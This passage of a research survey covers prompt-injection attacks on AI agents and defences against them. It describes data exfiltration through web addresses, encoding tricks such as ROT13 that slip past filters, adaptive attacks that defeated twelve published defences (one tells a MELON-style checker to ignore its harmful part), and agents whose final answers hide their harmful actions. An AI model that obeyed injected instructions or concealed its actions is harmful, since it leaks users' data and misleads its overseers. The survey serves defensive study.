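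| Model | Plain attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10% | 62.5% |
| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| gemma2:9b | 22% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26% | 27.5% |

To test whether the new wording overcame a refusal, Rahman and Kim removed the rule about keeping the token confidential. GPT-4o's leak rate on the reworded pages rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent. This rise was smaller than the difference between two identical runs of the experiment, so the rule had apparently done little. They conclude that the model treated the request as part of its task, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can matter more than its source.

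Small changes in wording had large effects. The success rates of five paraphrases of the checksum page ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them and kept the best would have succeeded about 96 percent of the time. Five paraphrases of the settings page averaged only 14 percent, although the original had worked every time. Thirteen pages built around new excuses failed in all 130 trials. A page that works is therefore valuable to an attacker, who can adapt it with little effort. The percentages in the table apply only to these particular pages, not to reworded attacks in general.

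A broader rule against revealing the token "in any form" cut leaks to zero in 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list of forbidden actions but dropped that phrase, GPT-4o leaked in 39 of 80 trials. A developer could easily write the weaker version and believe it was just as strict.

Both studies tested qwen2.5:7b. It leaked in 10 percent of Rahman and Kim's plain attacks and 62.5 percent of the reworded ones. In *Silent Egress*, 99 percent of the runs with a whole secret produced a request to the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues' example of injected text presents the request as a connectivity check required for security, so it resembles the reworded attacks. Their agent also had no rule about confidentiality.

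Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attacks. They also acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the context window and the system prompt contained only instructions for using the tool. These two choices affect the success rate in opposite directions, so 88 percent is neither a lower nor an upper bound for real products.

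### Checking the content or the destination

Rahman and Kim also tested filters on outgoing requests. The first searched each request for the exact token. In attacks that included instructions for GPT-4o to disguise the token, for example by writing it backwards, the leak rate was 56.7 percent without the filter and 50 percent with it. A second filter reversed the disguises before searching and stopped all of these leaks. The researchers then tried a disguise they had not designed the second filter to handle, ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The token got through in every trial.

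An allowlist doesn't need to recognise the secret, so it blocks any request to a destination that isn't on the list, even if the request carries an encoded token or only a four-character piece of one. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their result of zero leaks with the allowlist follows from its design and is not a discovery. They did not test split secrets, since their agent took only one action. An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests to sites that aren't on it.

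In real products, an approved site may pass data on, as Microsoft's services did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a very strict list of approved sites produces so many warnings that people may click through them without thinking.

Data sent to an approved service can still reach an attacker who has an account there. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude to upload private data to his own Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recommends limiting Claude's sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

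OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open those addresses automatically. If an address is not in the record, ChatGPT looks for another site or the user sees a warning. An address that someone has just created to carry a user's birthday should therefore fail the check.

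An attacker can still spell out a secret by making the agent choose among addresses already in the record, as ZombieAgent did with its prepared links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a large website probably has 36 recorded pages, enough for every letter and digit. It suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would make the attack harder, but an attacker with more pages could use a different set for each position in the secret.

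### A leak from ChatGPT

Yang, Na and Choi (May 2026) used ChatGPT, a commercial product, for both experiments in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, although their title refers to chatbot environments.

In the first, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The planted text presented the user's request and the start of the page as a worked example, then gave the attacker's task as the next thing to do. ChatGPT 5.3 carried out that task in 121 of 168 attempts, or 72 percent. An older method, falsely telling the model that the user's task is already finished, worked in 4 of 136 attempts. The new method requires the attacker to guess the user's request, but "summarise this page" is easy to guess.

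The 72 percent measures only how often ChatGPT followed the injected task, not how often data leaked. Yang and colleagues tested a complete leak separately, on ChatGPT 5.2, with a made-up birthday stored in the chatbot's memory. Hidden text on the first page sent ChatGPT to a second page, which contained a jailbreak. ChatGPT then requested a web address containing the birthday. The attacker's log shows all three requests within five seconds.

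This proves the leak was possible, but the researchers did not report a success rate for the whole sequence or test any defences. They wrote their prompts in Korean and noticed that small differences in tone could affect the result.

The log is dated 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI published its explanation of the address check. An address containing a made-up birthday was probably not already in OpenAI's record, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why ChatGPT opened it. OpenAI's developers may not have applied the check everywhere in its products, as Embrace The Red had warned could happen, but nothing in the study confirms this.

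Rahman and Kim got a different result when they tried some of their pages on ChatGPT, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. However, they counted a leak only if the token appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and their test did not involve sending data to another service. The two results are compatible because ChatGPT may be good at keeping a secret out of its answer but still send one out in a web request.

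### What the results imply for stronger models

Lan and colleagues tested only one small model, but they expect stronger models to be at greater risk, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better. The best evidence on stronger models comes from a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final answer that hid it.

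The participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a science test, yet attacks on it succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's training matters more than its general ability. These results are evidence against the prediction that stronger models leak more.

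The contest also suggests that the 95 percent silence rate in *Silent Egress* is not typical of every model. Besides getting the model to take a harmful action, an attack had to meet other conditions, chiefly that the final answer hide the action. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, the attack met these other conditions about 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are only roughly comparable with the *Silent Egress* rate because the contest's judges required more than a harmless-looking answer, and in some scenarios the answer also had to mislead the user.

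The low success rates do not mean that these models are safe. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker, because they knew which action to aim for and could read the earlier conversation. But the rates also include their failed experiments, and an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Even if each attempt independently had only a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139 attempts.

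The same caution applies to a score of zero. GPT-4o, an older model, scored zero on plain attacks but not when the attacks were reworded. The ChatGPT study shows that a newer commercial system could still be manipulated into a complete leak, but it does not show how often this happens.

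## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A model or defence that stops all the attacks on a fixed list may still fail when someone rewords them, as GPT-4o did. A stricter test lets the attacker see how the defence responds and try again. Researchers have run such tests since 2025, many of them in a simulated environment from 2024.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places an agent in four simulated workplaces with invented emails, bank accounts, hotels and chat messages. Each workplace has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

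| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

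In each test, the software puts the attacker's text where a stranger could have written it, for example in the body of an email, and gives the agent the user's request. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether it sent an email or moved money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

They report three measures:

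- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without doing anything harmful.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's task.

The first two are necessary because an agent that refuses all work would have a perfect security score.

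The most effective of the original attacks was a message claiming that another task had to come first. When it addressed both the model and the user by name, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 percent of pairs. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Attacks in the Slack environment, where strangers write much of what the tools return, succeeded 92 percent of the time, while one travel attack that required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details never succeeded.

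Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would be a poor test, and designed AgentDojo so others could add new ones. AgentDojo does not cover task tampering, because its attackers pursue goals separate from the user's request.

### Detectors, marked text and training

A detector is a separate classifier that looks for injections in what the agent reads. The original AgentDojo tests used a detector from the company Protect AI. It checks every tool result and stops the agent if it finds anything suspicious. Developers can add a detector without changing the main model, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

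Even when a detector correctly flags an attack, it can prevent the agent from completing the user's task, because many detectors discard the whole tool result, such as an entire email that contains one planted sentence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIPETTE* with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and an attack that imitates the markers of a chat. With Meta's PromptGuard detector, the attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but the agent completed the user's task in 16 percent of the attacked runs, compared with 32 percent without the detector. PromptGuard also depended on familiar wording. It stopped every attack that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, but 31 percent of attacks that drew on knowledge of the agent's tools still worked.

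Spotlighting marks text to show where it came from. In AgentDojo's version, software puts delimiters around each tool result, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any instructions inside them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result so that the model is less likely to neglect it. Both methods work only if the model follows the prompt instead of instructions in the tool result. Attacks using the imitation chat markers succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 46.2 percent of attempts without spotlighting and 45.7 percent with it.

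Developers can also train the model itself. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy teaches a model to give priority to instructions from more trusted sources. StruQ and SecAlign use examples with planted instructions in the data. For StruQ, developers record what the model does when the data is clean, add an injection, and train the model to do the same thing as before. In the notation of He and colleagues, training minimises

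$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid H'_t\big)\right]$$

Here *a*ₜ is the action the model took at step *t* with clean data, *H*′ₜ is the context window with the injection added, and π is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives that action in this context. The loss is small when the injection does not change the model's behaviour. SecAlign instead shows the model two responses to the same contaminated text, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

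A well-trained model could ignore a sentence planted in an email and still use the rest, whereas a detector that discards the email loses all of it. However, StruQ, SecAlign and the later Meta-SecAlign all trained their models on injections that people had written by hand or from templates. A fixed benchmark cannot show whether these models learned to ignore instructions in data generally or only those similar to the training examples.

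### Breaking twelve defences

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose defences of four kinds:

- Prompting: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which searches for wording that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
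- Training: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers.
- Detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret checks: Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are against prompt injection.

The secret checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behaviour. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the data, not the user.

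All the attacks repeat a cycle in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the best candidates and uses them to write new ones. For AgentDojo, a language model wrote eight variations at a time. The researchers ran each against the defended agent, and a second model rated how close each came to succeeding on a scale from 1 to 10. They used up to 800 queries per scenario. For other defences, they used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model to write texts that score well. They also tried a method that uses the target's internal calculations to choose better words, and held a contest for human attackers.

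The agents in the following results ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack uses AgentDojo's own message. Nasr and colleagues ran the attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and measured ordinary task completion on the full set of user tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
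| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

On this model, spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard and MELON looked perfect until the attacker adapted, which makes them the clearest examples of false reassurance. PIGuard worked best against the adaptive attacker, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

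The trained models did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96 percent. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried. Against Data Sentinel, they could switch the model from its assigned task to another, which it performed with over 80 percent accuracy. RPO failed against 98 percent of the adaptive jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers failed against 100 percent.

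The successful texts exploited the assumptions behind each defence. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request to the model, so the attacker presented the harmful action as a step needed to fulfil it. The trained models had learned not to follow instructions in data, so the attacker made the injected text look like it came from the system. To beat MELON, the attacker added a condition telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the harmful part, so the harmful tool call appeared in the first run but not in the second.

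OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was a partial exception. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on it, even with no added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered that to 47 percent and PIGuard to 49 percent, so both gave some protection. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would have broken these combinations too, but they didn't run one. They also left out designs such as CaMeL that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of these attacks could not have worked against such designs.

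### Does a real attacker get 800 tries?

Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the expense. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on rented processors.

A defender can reasonably reply that such a test overstates the risk to any particular user. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see its reasoning or tool calls, or get a score for each attempt. Hundreds of odd emails might also alert the victim or the company that runs the assistant. On this view, a defence that forces an attacker to make fifty attempts is useful even if one eventually succeeds.

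The argument is strongest for attackers who cannot practise. But many commercial assistants are open to anyone with an account, so an attacker can practise on their own copy and send the victim only the text that worked. The attacks in the table above also needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, far fewer than 800. An attacker can also do most of the work in advance. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning on 100 question-and-answer examples. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded on the first attempt 87 percent of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks, and essentially always within ten attempts. Training on more varied examples raised the first-attempt rate to 99 percent.

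Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, who are probably the majority on the public web. But a company guarding something valuable has to plan for careful, determined attackers.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Even a low success rate can become a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and calls this a meaningful risk. To see why, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

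$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The attacker reaches an even chance at the 69th attempt. If a better defence cuts *p* to 0.1 percent, the chance of a success in 100 attempts falls to 9.5 percent, and the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance. Lowering *p* proportionally increases the number of attempts needed, but as long as *p* is above zero, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

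Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be far off. The table compares Anthropic's results for its Claude models with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Because the figures come from different tests, the only valid comparison is between the last two columns of the same row.

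| Model and test | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

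The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, most likely because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the rest. The average is 1 percent, for which the formula gives 63 percent of targets beaten after 100 attempts, but the attacker would beat only 43 percent. AgentDojo had both easy and hard targets, from the Slack attacks that nearly always worked to the travel attack that never did.

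Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, so a success rate measured on first attempts will be too low for later ones. A defender can also respond to earlier attempts, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious messages. If an attacker sends one text to a thousand people who use the same assistant, those attempts are not independent either, because a text that works on one of them will probably work on many.

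A developer who wants to know what happens after 100 attempts should therefore allow 100 attempts and measure the result. The formula is still a useful warning against assuming that a 1 percent rate is safe.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest attracted more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their injections. They didn't know whether a defence was running. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios it also attempted.

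The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people had a chance at each scenario while the search ran once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. With spotlighting on, fewer than 1 percent of attempts against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, compared with 43.7 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without spotlighting, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 28.8 percent. This difference doesn't show that spotlighting made the model weaker, because different people may have attacked the two versions, some with much more skill or patience than others. Success rates per submission are a poor way to judge a defence when nobody controls who submits.

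In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported a contest in which participants attacked agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants found some strategies that worked across many tasks and several model families, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A developer who collects attacks by testing a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one.

Old attacks from a contest also become less useful for testing as new models appear. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1 percent of the attacks from that contest worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection was nearly solved.

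### A swarm of attacking agents

One automated attacker, published in November 2026, is a group of sixteen AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy for writing injections. The agents test their injections on the target, post notes on a shared board and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent gets at most 20 tries per scenario, so the group gets at most 320.

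Kurakin and colleagues also changed the attacker's goal. Most benchmarks use harmful goals, such as stealing money, which a model may refuse because they are harmful rather than because the order came from a stranger. The new test uses a random and usually harmless tool call instead. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a chemistry lesson and the attacker tries to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

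The strongest attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model at the time. The table gives the number of scenarios out of 100 in which each target resisted every attempt. The targets could reason before acting, but the attacker couldn't read that reasoning.

| Target | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
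| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The result depended heavily on the attacker. When the swarm ran on one of the three Flash models, Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario. A developer who tested only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score for a model that a stronger attacker could beat.

These results also show an attacker learning. If every try against Argon had the same chance of success, the number of unbroken scenarios should have dropped from 87 after 150 tries to about 74 after 320. It dropped to 66, which suggests that later tries were better than earlier ones. The effect was larger when the swarm could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Argon swarm left 35 scenarios unbroken after 150 tries when its list of strategies was empty and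 couldn't be updated, but only 5 when it could add to the list as it went.

The test is weaker evidence about actual damage, because Google switched off the defences that normally surround its Gemini models and because it is easier to get a model to make a harmless tool call than to carry out a theft. A separate trial used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and Google's outside defences on. A swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of them within 25 queries, and an existing open-source attack broke 2. The swarm's success rate was far below those in the main test, but it was also a weaker attacker and had fewer tries.

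Kurakin and colleagues defend their use of harmless goals by pointing out that an attacker can build a harmful result from innocent steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs, but together they amount to ransomware. Their test also measures whether a model checks the source of a request, which Zverev and colleagues described in 2024 as a gap in training. Argon is much better at this than its predecessors, but it still fails against a persistent attacker as capable as itself. The researchers conclude that developers should combine training with other defences. These could include the network controls that stop data from leaving after a model has been fooled.

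### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often use successful attacks to train the next version of a model. Zorz (2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The article, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, appeared on Help Net Security on 20 November 2026 and is based on the paper *PIPETTE*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology.

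He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 task pairs from *AgentDyn* (2026), a test environment similar to AgentDojo in which the agent has to change its plans as it works. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69 percent of the pairs and RL-Hammer in 33 percent. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's collection of attacks and tested both copies in 40 AgentDojo task pairs, using three attack methods that neither had seen. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B.

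They used two kinds of training. In imitation training, the model copies the correct actions from a clean run, as in StruQ. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task and gets a reward if it finishes the user's job without doing the attacker's. The table shows the number of the 40 pairs on which the most effective of the three attacks succeeded. The last column gives results for a third attacker that He and colleagues built.

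| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks collected with Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected with Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

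In the first two columns, PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But only the first row has a big gap, of eight pairs. The others differ by one or two, which could easily be chance. Zorz points out that the researchers chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages are not typical of ordinary use. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that training made either model worse than leaving it alone.

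He and colleagues suggest that the automated attackers keep reusing a few tricks. Once an attacking model fools the target by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by rewording that claim than by trying something different. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these features measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

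PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and the software breaks these descriptions down into a list of basic techniques. The extra reward for a new attack is

$$r=\Phi\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

where Φ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't, and ES is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain it. Rewording an old trick earns almost nothing.

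PIPETTE's collections were the largest and produced the strongest defence in every row, so a large number of attacks is not harmful in itself. The results fit the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but they do not prove it, because the three attackers also differed in how they sampled attacks.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15 to 16 percent after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. An agent that does so little gives an attacker fewer chances. With PIPETTE's own training method, the model completed 41 percent. This method makes the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and rewards individual words in the agent's output as well as the final result.

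The complete system also did well against attackers who adapted, who succeeded in at most 10 percent of the 40 pairs on the three models tested, with about 250 tries per task. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, already had instruction-hierarchy training, and before PIPETTE's training the same attacks had succeeded in up to 92.5 percent of pairs. But a model with only four billion parameters wrote the injections. Argon's perfect score against weaker swarms is a reason to test the system against a stronger attacker before trusting the 10 percent figure.

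### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The newest of these figures are for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. One set comes from an indirect injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security quotes the following chances of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
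|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The comparison is fair in that these models faced the same benchmark, but it comes from the developer of the top-ranked models and covers only 15 attempts.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, which reads and clicks on web pages. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The title overstates the evidence. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. They were not a random sample, so that limit may not hold, and a new attacker might succeed more often.

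Such a result can depend heavily on the software around the model, as tests of the previous model show. In May 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, VentureBeat reported. Both figures are for the model in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before acting. With that mode off and the safeguards on, the rate was already zero across the 129 environments.

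Safeguards helped less in another of Anthropic's tests. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6 percent chance of success without safeguards and a 57.1 percent chance with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A single figure for Opus 4.6 would hide this difference between settings.

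The one section on prompt injection in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and services such as mail. It gives a robustness score, where higher is better. Known attacks are a fixed list, so a high score would not show how the model handles an attacker who adapts. The score also cannot be compared with Anthropic's browser results or Google's swarm test, which used different tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts. None of these figures covers the newer Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and results for an earlier model are a poor guide to its successor. For example, the number of scenarios that survived the full swarm rose from 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66 for Gemini 4 Argon.

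## CaMeL and other designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Training and detectors make a model less likely to obey planted text, but a model that does obey can still use every tool it has. Some developers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and use ordinary software around it to limit the damage. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a proposal Willison made two years earlier.

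### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) splits an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes emails and web pages but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the privileged model's actions and passes work to the quarantined model.

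Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2. If the email contained an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model would have received it, and that model can't delete anything.

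The protection depends on never showing the quarantined model's text to the privileged model. Willison allowed one exception, for output that software can check against a fixed list. If the quarantined model sorts emails into four categories, a category name is too short and predictable to contain a new instruction.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also trick users into bypassing it. A planted instruction could make the summary include a block of scrambled private data and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

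### One request and two attacks

The proposal also had a flaw that Willison had missed. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with an example from the Google DeepMind paper. A user, Alice, asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

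In CaMeL, the privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

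The privileged model writes the program from Alice's words alone, before any part of the system has read the notes. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to forward all of Alice's mail. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a value for the title or the address. The program has no line that forwards the mailbox, and nothing in the notes can add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only change the value stored in a variable.

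That still allows a different attack, in which the attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with another one and the quarantined model copies it out. The program runs as written and sends Alice's document to the attacker. The interpreter can require the answer to be formatted as an email address, but the attacker's address passes that check. Fixing the program in advance stops text in the notes from changing which steps run, but those steps still use data from the notes.

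### The label rule

CaMeL deals with the altered address through information flow control. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes a new value from existing ones, the interpreter derives the new value's tags from theirs, a technique known as taint tracking.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the usual rule for combining such tags. If the program makes *z* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

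$$\mathrm{writers}(z)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{writers}(x_i),\qquad \mathrm{readers}(z)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{readers}(x_i)$$

When a result combines several sources, anyone who could have written any of them could have influenced it, and only people who may read all of them may read it.

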